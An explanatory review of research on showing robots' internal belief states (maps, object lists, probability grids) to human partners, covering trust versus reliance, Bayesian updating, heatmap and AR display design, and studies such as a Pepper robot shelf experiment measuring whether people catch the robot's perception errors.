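# Showing an AI agent's internal beliefs to its human partner: error detection, trust and oversight

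## What does it mean to show an agent's beliefs to its partner?

Robots and software agents keep an internal account of the world, such as a map, a list of recognised objects, or a probability for each place where something might be. They use this account to choose their actions, so when it is wrong they act wrongly, often with no visible sign until the consequences appear. A designer can show part of the account to the agent's human partner as a picture on a tablet, a line of text or a spoken sentence. A fair number of experiments have studied whether this helps people find the agent's mistakes or only makes them trust it more, but the question is still open.

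Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building for survivors, and a firefighter follows it with a tablet showing the robot's map. The robot scans a storeroom with its camera, detects nobody, and colours the room grey, for empty. A moment later, the firefighter walks past the door and hears a voice inside.

She might correct the map so that the robot turns back, which is what the display is for. She might ignore the display and look into the storeroom herself, while the robot carries on with its false map. Or she might decide that she misheard, because the robot has cameras and a depth sensor and she has only one muffled sound through a door. In that case the display has done harm, since without it she would have gone in.

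She should not always trust what she hears over the robot's map. If the voice came from a radio, the map was right, and her correction sends the robot back to an empty room. This is a false alarm, a report of an error where the agent was right. If a partner raises enough false alarms, the search takes longer than it would have with the robot alone.

### The belief state and its display

A *belief state* is what an agent currently represents as true or probable about the world, itself or its partner, and uses to choose its actions. The word "belief" implies nothing here about minds or experience. *RoboSherlock* (2019), which describes a perception system for household robots, treats "belief state" and "world model" as synonyms. The robot's control program uses the belief state both to select the next action and to formulate the next query to the perception system. If the belief state wrongly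 records the storeroom as empty, the program has little reason to query the cameras about it again, so the error tends to persist.

Formal definitions vary. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, use a set of objects with their classes and locations. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines a belief state more abstractly, as the set of possible states of the world consistent with the observations so far. (The definition there is for a human watching a robot, but it fits any observer.) After each new observation *o*, the observer replaces the old set *b* with

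*b′* = { *s′* : some action *a* leads from some state *s* in *b* to *s′*, and *a* and *s′* would together produce *o* }.

Every state in the new set must therefore come from a state in the old one. If the survivor cannot move and the camera sweep has ruled out every state with a person in the storeroom, no later update can bring one back. An observation that contradicted every remaining state would empty the set and reveal the problem, but a robot without a microphone never makes that observation. A robot that keeps probabilities is somewhat better off, because it can raise a room from 2% back to 60%, though it still needs evidence to do so.

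A *belief display* is any picture, text or speech that presents part of an agent's belief state to a person. The *partner* is the person who sees the display and works with or supervises the agent.

A display is *faithful* if it shows the content the agent acts on. Suppose the robot's planner works from probabilities, but the tablet greys out every room with less than a 10% chance of being occupied. The firefighter then sees a room as empty when the planner gives it an 8% chance and plans to return if there is time, so the display doesn't quite match the belief. In a worse design, the tablet shows a separate summary that the planner never uses, so her corrections have no effect on what the robot does. Faithfulness is different from truth. The firefighter needs a faithful display even when the agent's belief is false, because it lets her see the error.

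*Checkability* is how well the partner can compare a displayed belief with independent evidence and find it wrong. It depends on the partner's position as much as on the display. Someone standing at the door can check the grey storeroom, but a commander in a van outside hardly can. The form of the display also matters. "Search 83% complete" may rest on the same false belief as the grey room, but a person who heard a voice behind the door would not notice that it contradicted the percentage.

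### Trust is an attitude, reliance is something people do

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, on which much later work builds, defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting, following or leaving unchecked what the agent says or does. The firefighter who walks on past the storeroom relies on the map, even if she doubts it and follows it only because she is out of time. Lee and See state that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, since reliance also depends on factors such as time pressure and the effort of using the automation.

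*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how reliable the agent is in the case at hand. A robot that is right about 95 rooms in 100 deserves a good deal of trust in general, but much less about a room where a voice can be heard. Lee and See define the specificity of trust as the degree to which a person attaches it to a particular component or function. For example, the firefighter might reasonably trust the robot's floor plan while doubting its detection of people.

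*Overtrust* is trust or reliance greater than the agent's reliability warrants. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) distinguish four cases, in which an operator accepts or overrides an agent that is either accurate or inaccurate. They add a fifth, in which the operator rightly overrides the agent but replaces its answer with one that is equally wrong. This would happen if the firefighter heard the voice and rightly doubted the map, but then marked the room next door, which was also wrong.

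The literature does not keep to these distinctions. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 65 papers and finds that "appropriate trust" and related terms often have more than one definition. Some papers define appropriate trust as a match between a system's perceived and actual performance. One computes it as the share of tasks in which participants followed the model when it was right or rejected it when it was wrong, which measures reliance. A report that a display "improved trust" could therefore mean that people liked the agent more or that they made better decisions.

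Understanding comes between feeling and deciding, and is usually called *situation awareness*. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes the term from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who defines it as perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Kolb and colleagues describe a common way to measure it, which is to pause the task and question the person about the surroundings. Someone can do well on those questions and still miss the agent's error. The firefighter may be able to list the rooms the robot has marked as empty, including the storeroom, and still walk on without realizing that the robot is wrong about the storeroom.

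### Perception, inference, plan and reason

Designers often speak of making an agent "transparent", which could mean putting any of these on the firefighter's tablet:

- what the robot perceives: the camera image of the storeroom, with no outline drawn around a person;
- what it infers, and how surely: "storeroom empty, 97%";
- what it plans: a line on the map leading to the stairwell;
- why: "storeroom skipped because the detector found nobody".

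Only perception and inference are belief displays in the full sense, and they help in different ways. The camera image gives the firefighter an idea of what information the robot had, which people are poor at guessing. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) showed 30 people a video in which someone moved a ball between two noisy containers while a blackout curtain blocked a humanoid robot's view. They recorded where each viewer glanced before the robot pointed to the ball's location. Only eight viewers gave a usable glance, and all eight glances were consistent with the viewer assuming that the robot had heard the move. That is a small sample, but if the firefighter makes the same assumption, she will think the grey mark already takes the voice into account and will be more likely to doubt herself.

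Telling people in advance what a robot can sense may not be enough to correct this. In another experiment by Thellman and Ziemke, viewers who read such a notice predicted the robot correctly in 63% of cases, compared with 44% for those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Watching the robot at work had a larger effect, with correct predictions rising from 26% to 69% over five trials.

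The voice contradicts the inference, whose "97%" is harder to use than it looks. The National Academies distinguish uncertainty in the data, in their interpretation, in the projection of future events and in the outcome of a decision. For the storeroom, these could mean smoke on the lens, a detector that mistakes a crouching person for a sack, the chance that a survivor crawls in later, and the consequences of skipping the room. The 97% combines whichever of these the engineers included, so she cannot tell from it whether hearing a voice should change it.

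A plan does not by itself show the belief behind it. A robot's planned route to the stairwell may bypass the storeroom because the robot believes the room is empty, or because its battery is low. Much work on understandable robots concerns plans and intentions. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) uses the established term *legibility* for a robot's ability to communicate its intentions clearly through its movements. A robot that wrongly believes the storeroom is empty can move past it legibly, making its goal clear without revealing the mistake.

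A *recommendation* proposes what the partner should do, such as "search the stairwell next". The firefighter can check a belief such as "the storeroom is empty" with a single observation, but to reject a recommendation she has to weigh it against everything else she might do. The recommendation may be good even if the belief behind it is false, since there may be more people on the stairs than in the storeroom. An agent can also be right about every room and still send her to the wrong one.

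An *explanation* given afterwards is also different. The National Academies distinguish display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, from explainability, which covers the reasoning behind a past action. The committee thinks people in fast operations will decide mainly from the real-time display, while explanations will improve their understanding for next time. That seems right for the storeroom, where the robot is already on the stairs by the time an explanation arrives. *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots* (2022) points out that explanations are by nature incomplete approximations of the actual decision process. An explanation can therefore also fail by misdescribing how the robot used the facts, even if every fact in it is true.

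Experiments seldom separate these contents. The influential scheme of Chen and colleagues has three levels. The first shows the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions, the second shows its reasoning and the constraints it considers, and the third shows its predictions and their uncertainty. The scheme is sensible for designing interfaces, but it has no separate level for beliefs about the surroundings, and its first level mixes them with plans. When an experimenter adds a level and performance improves, it is therefore hard to tell whether seeing the agent's beliefs contributed.

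### Errors the agent does not know about

A robot can announce some of its failures. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* (2024), a study in which museum visitors checked what a Pepper robot had recorded about objects on a shelf, observes that earlier research concentrated on such failures. For example, a robot gets stuck on a carpet, or cannot lift an object because another lies on top of it. The plan halts and the software registers this, so the remaining problem is how to tell the person.

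In the storeroom, however, the detector returned no person, and it would have returned the same result had the room been empty. Nothing inside the robot distinguishes the two situations, so it cannot report the error. A confidence figure helps when the robot is unsure, but the software computes it from the same images, and the figure can be just as high when the robot is wrong. The correction has to come from evidence the robot does not have: another sensor, a later visit, or someone at the door. Here that person is the firefighter, and she can find the error only if she can see that the robot believes the room is empty.

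Robots that model their partners' beliefs can still have false beliefs of their own, and some are built in a way that hides this problem. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning on Human Mental State* (2022) presents a planner that tracks where a person's beliefs have diverged from the facts. It assumes that the robot always knows the facts, and leaves cases where the robot's own beliefs diverge to future work. This assumption makes the planning problem tractable but excludes cases like the storeroom example.

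Kolb and colleagues measure the error of the robot's own map and note that a poor map may misinform people, but their design checks the person's beliefs only against that map. The robot follows a person through a house, estimates which objects the person could have seen, and copies those objects from its map into its model of what the person believes. When the two later differ by more than a set distance, the robot counts the person as mistaken and can notify them if the object matters to their task. The model of the person draws only on the robot's map and its updates, so it cannot represent a person who has learned something the robot missed. A search robot built this way could not represent the voice and could only remind the firefighter that the storeroom is empty.

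### Correction or persuasion

Two expectations about belief displays follow from all this, and they pull in opposite directions.

One view is that showing an agent's beliefs lets its partner correct them. In the shelf study, the hope is that once the robot conveys its knowledge in a shared form, the user can inspect, verify and correct it. Chen and colleagues predict that transparency will not always raise trust, since a person who sees more of an unreliable agent should trust it less. If they are right, the grey storeroom should make the firefighter somewhat less confident in the robot, and with good reason.

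On the other view, showing a belief persuades the partner to accept it. A map with crisp walls and shaded rooms looks carefully measured even when it isn't. The National Academies cite research in which explanations raised trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they gave people no meaningful new information. Those findings may not carry over to maps, but if they do, showing the grey room can persuade the firefighter to doubt what she heard.

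Higher trust is compatible with both views. Chen, Barnes and colleagues, summarising simulation experiments with two military interfaces, report that as the agents became more transparent, operators performed better and perceived the agents as more trustworthy. Someone who expects correction can conclude that people learned, accurately, that the agents were good, while someone who expects persuasion can ask what happened when the agent was wrong. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to run trials in which the displayed belief is false and the partner has the means to know it, and record what the partner does.

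## How does a robot's belief state become a display?

The grey room on the firefighter's tablet is the product of several conversions. Sensors produce readings, software turns the readings into a stored belief, and a drawing program turns part of that belief into a picture. Each step discards information, and the partner's chance of catching a mistake depends on what survives. The steps are easiest to follow in robots with explicit beliefs, which an engineer can look up in memory as a map or a table. (A neural network holds no such table, so displaying its beliefs takes other methods.)

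### From sensor reading to stored belief

An *occupancy map* divides the floor into small cells and stores the probability that something solid fills each one. When a laser beam crosses six cells and bounces back from the seventh, the software lowers the probability for the six and raises it for the seventh. Cells that no beam has reached keep their starting value, often 50%.

An *object list* has an entry for each thing the robot has recognised, with a class such as "chair", a position and usually a confidence score. Before adding an entry, the software must decide whether the score is high enough and whether the chair is already on the list or is a different one. A *probability grid* looks like an occupancy map but stores another quantity, such as the chance that each cell contains a survivor.

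Because sensors make errors, a single reading should change a probability without making it 0 or 1. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2022), in *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness*, ran an experiment modelled on the computer game Minesweeper, in which a simulated drone scans a grid of 45 squares, four of which hide a mine. Its sensor reports a mine in 10% of scans of empty squares (false positives) and misses the mine in 1% of scans of mined squares (false negatives).

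Before any scan, each square has a 4 in 45 chance of hiding a mine, or about 9%. After one positive reading, the chance is

*P*(mine | positive) = (0.99 × 4/45) / (0.99 × 4/45 + 0.10 × 41/45) = 3.96 / (3.96 + 4.10) ≈ 0.49

After a sensor that detects 99% of mines reports one in a square, the square is still slightly more likely to be empty, because so many squares are empty. If the drone scans the whole grid once, it should produce about four correct reports and about four false ones.

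A second positive reading raises the 49% to about 91%. Each positive reading multiplies the odds of a mine by 0.99/0.10, or 9.9, and each negative reading divides them by 0.90/0.01, or 90. A negative reading from this sensor therefore changes the odds much more than a positive one. It takes an unscanned square from 9% to 0.1%, and a square with two positives from 91% back to about 10%. Some participants in the experiment wanted an explanation when a square that had looked very likely to hold a mine suddenly looked much less likely to, a change that a single negative reading could have caused.

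These figures depend on two simplifying assumptions, that squares are independent of each other and that readings are too. There are exactly four mines, so evidence of a mine in one square slightly lowers the probability in all the others. The assumption about readings can cause larger errors. If a bottle cap sets off a real detector once, it will probably set it off again, so the second reading adds almost nothing and the probability should stay near 49%. Similarly, a robot that looks into the storeroom three times from the same doorway may miss the same crouching person each time. Software that counts these as three separate looks will store a very confident belief based on what is really one look.

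### The same numbers as a colour, a marker and a sentence

Tabrez and colleagues displayed the grid as a heatmap in *augmented reality* (AR), in which a headset draws graphics over the wearer's view of the real scene. The squares ranged from dark purple for a low probability to bright yellow for a high one. The table compares the heatmap with an alternative they could have used, a marker on every square above 50%. The colour columns give each colour's position between the darkest (0) and the brightest (100), assuming that the logarithmic scale runs from a probability of 0.1% to 100%.

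| Readings so far | Probability of a mine | Colour, linear scale | Colour, logarithmic scale | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One negative | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | No |
| None | 9% | 9 | 65 | No |
| Two positive, one negative | 10% | 10 | 66 | No |
| One positive | 49% | 49 | 90 | No |
| Two positive | 91% | 91 | 99 | Yes |

The heatmap preserves the ranking of all 45 squares and gives a rough idea of the differences between them, but it doesn't show how much evidence is behind each colour. A square the drone has never scanned and one with conflicting readings have nearly the same colour. The partner might want to treat them differently, because the first needs a scan and the second may contain something that confuses the sensor.

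The marker loses far more information than the heatmap, but it is easier to check. If someone opens a marked box and finds it empty, the marker was wrong. Opening a box that the heatmap rated at 49% proves very little, because about half of such boxes should be empty. To find out that the 49% is wrong, a person would have to open many boxes of that colour and count how many are empty. This is a drawback of showing probabilities to people whose job is to notice errors.

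A spoken sentence such as "There is probably a mine in front of you" covers only one square and doesn't specify whether "probably" means 55% or 91%. But speech can include evidence that the colours leave out, such as "The sensor reported a mine here twice and then reported nothing." A partner who knows about the bottle cap can use that evidence. Describing all 45 squares this way would take minutes, and the drone would change some of the probabilities in that time.

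Research gives designers only limited help with this choice. In their 2014 report, Chen and colleagues recommend graphics for comparing uncertainties and warn that numerical probabilities confuse people. For example, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it looks like a fivefold increase when expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. But they also call the literature "anything but clear" on how best to represent uncertainty, and cite findings that graphics improved decisions in some cases and not in others.

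### Rendering choices that can mislead

With the threshold at 50%, a square at 49% looks the same as one at 0.1%, just as the tablet that greyed out every room below 10% hid the planner's 8%. A threshold of 40% would mark the 49% square, but about half of the markers would then be false after one full sweep. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many false markers the partner must tolerate in order to miss fewer mines, and the partner usually can't see that anyone made this decision.

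Tabrez and colleagues used a logarithmic colour scale because decisions in their game depended more on differences between low probabilities than between high ones. That is reasonable, but the table shows two side effects. The step from 49% to 91% takes up only about a tenth of the colour range, and an unscanned square is already much of the way to yellow, so someone who assumes the scale is linear will think the whole floor is dangerous.

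Omissions are harder to notice than odd colours. If the object list contains no chair, there may be no chair, the detector's score may have fallen below the cutoff, or the robot may never have looked. Using the same shade of grey for "searched and found nobody" and "not searched" would create a similar ambiguity. One remedy is to display the sensor data itself. *SENSAR* (2020), which describes an AR tool for robots, points out that depth readings drawn over a workstation also reveal what the robot failed to detect, because the person sees a real object with no data on it.

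Another remedy is to draw the limits of the sensor. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Han and Wang, 2025) describes people who expected a robot to hand them a cup that was outside its field of view, which was less than 60° wide. Han and Wang designed four AR indicators that show where a Pepper robot's field of view ends. Such an indicator could show the firefighter that the camera never covered the corner behind the storeroom door.

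Data also go stale. Unless the software ages its entries, a room that the robot searched at 10:02 is still just as grey at 10:30, although someone may have crawled in since. An experiment with RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended route changes for a convoy, suggests that printing the time can backfire. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports that participants chose routes better when the agent gave a reason ("Dense Fog ahead") than when it only announced a recommendation. The advantage disappeared when the message also gave the age of the information ("Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour"). The review suggests that people may have found the time ambiguous, which is plausible because they had to work out for themselves whether fog clears in an hour.

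Chen and colleagues describe a more processed alternative, which uses green, yellow and red to show how reliable each source is, based partly on the age of its information. Under high workload, performance dropped less for people who saw these colours than for people who didn't. The colours save users from having to interpret the age themselves, but also hide it from users who could make use of it, such as someone who knows about fog.

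A partner can miss changes in the robot's beliefs even when the display is up to date. Some of Tabrez and colleagues' participants had trouble noticing when the heatmap changed outside their field of view and suggested that the system notify them of new likely mines.

### The SAT model and its place for uncertainty

A designer also has to choose which parts of the belief state to show. One guide is Chen and colleagues' three-level *Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency* (SAT) model. It turns Endsley's levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person knows, into levels of what the interface should provide. It also draws on a standard description of software agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

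For level 1 (state, goals and plans), one interface for unmanned vehicles draws a proposed route as a dashed line on a map and makes the line solid once the operator confirms it. For level 2 (reasoning), larger icons can mark vehicles that would arrive earlier, and more opaque icons can mark those with better equipment, so an operator can quickly see why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. For level 3 (predictions), shading on a map can show how risky each area is.

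Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels don't have to build on each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, not the reasoning.

Uncertainty belongs to level 3 because the model attaches it to predictions. This fits the mine grid badly, since the 49% describes what is in the square now, not a forecast. Later experiments treated uncertainty more flexibly. In a 2017 study that the 2018 review describes, people monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. The level 1 display included icons for what the robot perceived around it, and the researchers added uncertainty separately, as auras around some of those icons. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better with all three levels than with only the first two, but adding the auras brought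 no further improvement.

In another experiment in the same review, participants chose between an agent's plans for unmanned vehicles. They performed best when the display included the uncertainty layer, but they responded more slowly as the display grew more detailed. The people watching the supply robot could describe its situation well without the auras, so the two results are compatible if showing uncertainty mainly helps people who have to accept or reject something.

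Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, present a rival model with a more natural place for beliefs about the surroundings. It includes an "environment model", through which a robot communicates what it knows about terrain, weather and threats, separately from its task and its decision logic. They also warn that extra information can make users less certain if it is irrelevant or excessive.

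### Drawing beliefs over the real scene

Robot developers relied on belief displays before most human partners did. Tools such as RViz, a viewer for the widely used Robot Operating System, draw a robot's map, laser readings and planned path on a screen so that engineers can work out why the robot drove into a chair. Engineers can also pause the robot and read its logs, but a partner in the field can do neither, so researchers have tried putting the information where the partner is already looking.

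In *Come See This! Augmented Reality to Enable Human-Robot Cooperative Search* (2018), a robot finds targets, shares the results through AR and guides its human teammate to the right one. *ARROCH* (2021) observes that most earlier AR research only showed people the robot's status and left them to adapt to it. Its system also lets people communicate back to the robots.

Drawing a belief in place should make it easier to check. If the grey tint lies on the storeroom door itself, the firefighter doesn't have to match a floor plan to the building while she listens for voices. But this only works if the tint is on the correct door. The robot and the headset each measure positions from their own origin, so the same door has different coordinates in each. Software has to find the rotation and shift that convert one set of coordinates into the other, a step called *registration*.

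Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, describe a two-stage method. The robot and the headset first detect the same printed marker, which gives a rough conversion between their coordinates. The software then repeatedly adjusts the conversion to reduce the distance between each point in the robot's laser scans and the nearest surface in the headset's 3D map of the room. It keeps adjusting while people move about, because a rotation error of just 5° shifts a mark ten metres away by almost 90 centimetres.

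A misplaced mark makes the display unfaithful even when every number in the robot's memory is right. For example, the robot searches a room and is right about it, but the headset puts the grey tint on the room next door. The firefighter hears someone in the tinted room and concludes that the robot has made a mistake. Her correction would be a false alarm caused entirely by the headset.

### Robots that show what has changed

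A display can show only what has changed since an earlier visit, rather than everything the robot has stored. Researchers from the US Army and the University of California, San Diego, presented such a system in 2020. Tech Briefs' *Robot detects and shares changes in 3D in real time* describes a small ground robot that patrols an area with a laser scanner, compares its readings with previous ones, and sends the changes to a teammate's AR glasses. The US Army's *Army robo-teammate can detect, share 3-D changes in real-time* reports that most academic research on such interfaces had stayed in laboratories, where external instruments handled the calculations needed to share information between person and robot.

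The follow-up work focused on making the changes understandable. *Designing a mixed reality interface for autonomous robot-based change detection* (Reardon, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) presents ways to group the changes and let the user interact with them, since a patrolling robot can generate a great many. *Factors affecting human understanding of augmented reality visualization of changes* (Reardon, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) draws on several user studies of the system and explains that it divides the work between robots and people because robots are better at detecting that something has moved, while people are better at judging what the change means for the mission.

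This division of labour suits error detection because the robot doesn't have to decide whether a shifted pile of rubble matters, and the person gets a short list of specific claims to check on the spot. But if the robot overlooked the survivor on both visits, the two scans match and the display highlights nothing. The scans also need accurate registration, because even a slight misalignment will make them differ along every wall.

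### Augmented reality compared with a phone

AR displays often contain more information than the displays researchers compare them with, which makes it hard to tell whether AR itself helps. Qu and colleagues compared an AR headset with a phone app that gave the same information. They randomly assigned 15 people to each and had them work with a robot dog in a cluttered room of about 9 by 7 metres. The robot went ahead to scan tables, and participants solved word puzzles at the tables it selected. Both interfaces showed the robot's position, its planned path, the progress of each scan and the route to the next table. The phone showed all of this on a map, while the headset drew it in the room and added a small map in the corner of the display.

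The researchers froze the task three times to test participants' situation awareness of the robot and the surroundings. At the first freeze, 13 of the 15 AR users knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. Of the individual questions about the robot's location or movement, only this one showed a significant difference. The researchers note that the second was easy and that participants could hear the robot during the third. AR did not reliably help participants understand or predict the robot. It also made no significant difference on any of the nine questions about the surroundings, which included a remote-controlled car crossing the participant's path and an obstacle at head height.

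Eye tracking suggests why. Phone users spent 65% of their fixation time (the time their eyes rested on something) on the screen. AR users spent only 35% on the small map, but another 28% on the graphics drawn in the room, so both groups spent about 30% on the physical room. Although AR users were not measurably more aware of the room, they agreed less strongly than phone users that the interface distracted them from the real environment, and they showed a weak tendency to feel more confident about noticing unexpected changes.

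The study did not test whether people catch a robot's errors, because a researcher drove the robot along a fixed path and triggered the markers on schedule, so participants had no false beliefs to find. It is still relevant to the voice in the storeroom, because independent evidence is only useful to a partner who notices it. Most of the AR group had used such a headset once or twice, and the rest never had. Qu and colleagues think practice may free some attention for the surroundings. For now, they recommend displaying less, for example by replacing the continuous line on the floor with signs at a few key points.

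## Do people notice a robot's mistakes when they can see what it believes?

Several well-known experiments on robot displays, like the comparison of headset and phone, gave people no errors to find. They measured how well people understood a robot that was working properly, so the reader has to guess what would have happened if the robot had been wrong. A few experiments come closer to the firefighter's situation, and how they count matters a good deal.

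### Hits, misses and false alarms

When a robot displays a belief, its partner can dispute it or let it stand. Disputing a false belief is a *hit*, and letting one stand is a *miss*. Disputing a true belief is a *false alarm*, and letting one stand is a *correct acceptance*.

Suppose a robot displays 100 beliefs, 10 of which are wrong, and its partner disputes 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the true ones.

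| | Partner disputes it | Partner lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false beliefs | 8 hits | 2 misses |
| 90 true beliefs | 4.5 false alarms | 85.5 correct acceptances |

Two errors remain, and the partner has disputed four or five true beliefs. She judged 93.5 of the 100 beliefs correctly, only slightly more than the 90 that someone would score by accepting every belief without looking at the display.

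The harm from false alarms depends on what the robot does with an objection. If it checks again, false alarms only take time. If it simply overwrites its belief, each one creates a new error, though the map still improves overall, from 10 errors to 6.5. But if the robot starts out right about 95 rooms in 100, the same partner removes four of its five errors and adds 4.75 new ones, so the map gets slightly worse. At these rates, she improves the map of a robot that overwrites its beliefs only if more than about 6% of them are wrong.

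Hits alone say little, because anyone can catch every error by disputing everything. Psychologists therefore separate a person's ability to tell true from false from her general readiness to object. The usual measure of the ability is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who guesses gets 0, and the partner in the example gets 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. A more suspicious partner with the same *d′* might catch 93% of the errors while disputing 16% of the true beliefs. She would find about one more error than the first partner, at the price of ten more false alarms.

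A display might give the partner evidence that helps her tell the robot's mistakes from its correct actions, which would raise *d′*. Or it might only make her more trusting or more wary, which would lower or raise hits and false alarms together. Experimenters can distinguish these effects only if they report both rates and include a group that sees no display.

### The shelf in the museum

*Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, the 2024 study with museum visitors in Vienna, comes closest to testing this question directly. The robot's mistakes were real errors made by an ordinary object detector running on a Pepper robot's camera, whereas experiments on robot failure often script the mistakes in advance.

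Each of the 31 participants taught the robot Pepper where six objects belonged by arranging them in a cupboard. The objects were two kinds of glue, tape, a measuring tape, a multimeter and soldering tin. Pepper scanned the shelves for about ten seconds and then reported what it had recorded. Each participant did this three times. Pepper described the positions aloud once, drew them on its tablet as labelled icons once, and did both once, in varying order. It then asked whether the record was correct. If the participant said no, Pepper moved to the right, scanned again and gave a new report. Afterwards the participant wrote on a form whether the robot had made mistakes about the objects' positions, or any other mistakes.

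Pepper scanned the cupboard 122 times and made mistakes in 58 of those scans. In total, it missed 69 objects, located 4 in the wrong place and reported 7 that were not there (five markers and two pairs of pliers, which the detector was trained to recognise but nobody had given to the participants).

The 93 interactions, three for each person, divide as follows.

| What happened | Interactions |
|---|---|
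| Object detection made no error, and the participant reported none | 41 |
| Object detection made an error, and the participant identified it | 31 |
| The participant reported an error, but object detection had made none | 12 |
| The participant's judgement was wrong, incomplete or unclear | 9 |

The shelf study concludes that participants correctly identified whether the robot had made a detection error in 90.3% of cases (84 of 93). This figure counts the 12 interactions in the third row as successes, and perhaps some of them were. Those interactions involved other kinds of error, such as Pepper failing to recognise what someone said. A participant who complained only about such an error made no mistake about the shelf, but one who blamed the record of the objects raised a false alarm. The study does not separate these cases. If none of the 12 counts as a success, the figure falls to 72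 of 93, or 77%.

Separate rates for hits and false alarms are more useful than either total. Detection errors occurred in 39 interactions (11 in the first round, 11 in the second and 17 in the third), and participants fully identified them in 31, a hit rate of 79%. In the 54 interactions without detection errors, one participant reported an unspecified error that the researchers could not trace. If all 12 doubtful cases were also false alarms, the total would be 13, so the false-alarm rate lies between 2% and 24%. Both rates are for a whole record of six objects, not for single beliefs. The hit rate is respectable, but the range for false alarms is too wide to show whether such a partner would improve a good robot's map or make it worse.

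### Noticing an error and telling the robot

In 7 of the 31 successful cases, the participant told Pepper that its record was correct, then wrote on the form that the record was wrong. These participants noticed the error, but a robot that relied on what they told it would have kept the wrong record and later put the glue in the wrong place.

Some of the nine cases in the last row also look like failures to speak up. One participant heard Pepper leave out three objects and remarked to the researcher, in a questioning way, that things were missing but that the robot was right about the others, but then told the robot there was no error and reported none on the form. Another nodded at each position Pepper announced, stopped nodding when it mentioned pliers, and reported nothing. A third twice reported one missing object when two were missing. The researchers suspect that people who have found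 one error may stop looking for more.

Some people may have seen a mistake and let it pass because a wrong record had no consequences. Pepper could not pick anything up, and the study acknowledges that this may have made people less careful. Some may also have kept quiet out of politeness towards a talking machine, though nobody tested that. Experimenters should ask about errors in more than one way, because the answers to the robot alone would have shown more misses, while the forms alone would not have shown that people did not tell the robot about some errors they had noticed.

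### What a group without a display would have added

All three versions displayed the robot's record in some form, so the study shows that people can find errors with such a display, but not how many they found because of it. The neat icons may also have led a few people to dismiss doubts they would otherwise have acted on. A useful control group would have watched Pepper scan the cupboard and then guessed, without seeing its record, which objects it had missed.

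Some participants would probably have guessed well because they were testing the robot. Eleven said in interviews that they had done so, for example by placing one object inside or behind another. Nobody hid an object completely in the first round, but participants did so four times in the second and five times in the third. One participant, who had turned a tube of glue on its side to see whether the robot would make a mistake, asked the interviewer, "It was mean, wasn't it?" People who try to cause an error know where to look for it, but the firefighter does not. The 79% is therefore probably somewhat high for people who simply work alongside a robot.

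The researchers see value in provoking a robot's mistakes when little is at stake, because people learn its limits that way. They call this "productive failure". Robohub's *How to help humans understand robots* reports a similar argument from the researcher Serena Booth, who holds that people need to see a robot get things wrong to understand what it is not.

A single mistake can also lead people to misunderstand how the robot works. One participant forgot the soldering tin and left it beside the shelf. The software had defined the shelf as slightly wider than it was, so Pepper recorded the tin as being on it. The participant wrongly concluded that the robot had a fixed list of objects and looked for exactly those every time.

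Of the 31 people, 23 preferred speech and picture together, 7 preferred the picture alone and one preferred speech alone. They also reported less frustration with the combination, about 10 points on a scale of 100, compared with 15 for either form by itself. In interviews, some said that two forms gave them a double confirmation. The second form does help confirm the message, since a person who mishears a word can read it, but it doesn't confirm that the belief is correct. Pepper's speech and icons came from the same stored record, so they would agree even when the record was wrong. Five of the nine faulty judgements occurred with speech alone and two with each of the other versions, which is too few to say that any version made people better at finding errors.

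### Finding the cause of a failure

Once a partner knows that something is wrong, she still has to work out what. In the 2019 paper *Towards using transparency mechanisms to build better mental models*, Ramaraj, Sahay and colleagues studied this with a robot called Rosie, which learns tasks from spoken instructions. They showed 12 failed exchanges to 64 people recruited online. In one, a human teacher tells Rosie that three locations in a line are captured, and Rosie replies that it does not see that. Participants chose the reason for each failure from a list with one correct answer and stated how confident they were.

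How hard it was to find the cause of a failure depended largely on the terms involved. Some failures involved only ordinary terms, such as colours. Others involved terms that a robot may define in its own way, such as "size" or "diagonal", or terms whose definition nobody could infer from the word, such as "captured", which Rosie had learned to mean that an object lies below a red block. Without help, participants found the right cause for 77.7% of the failures with ordinary terms, but for only 28.9% of those with unclear terms.

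Each participant worked on some failures without help and on others with one or both of two aids. One aid answered questions about what Rosie saw and what its terms meant. The other was a visual display that labelled each object with the properties Rosie had assigned to it, listed the relations between objects at the side, and could highlight, for example, everything Rosie considered captured.

| Help available | Correct cause found, unclear terms |
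|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Visual display | 43.7% |
| Questions and answers | 53.3% |
| Both | 55.5% |

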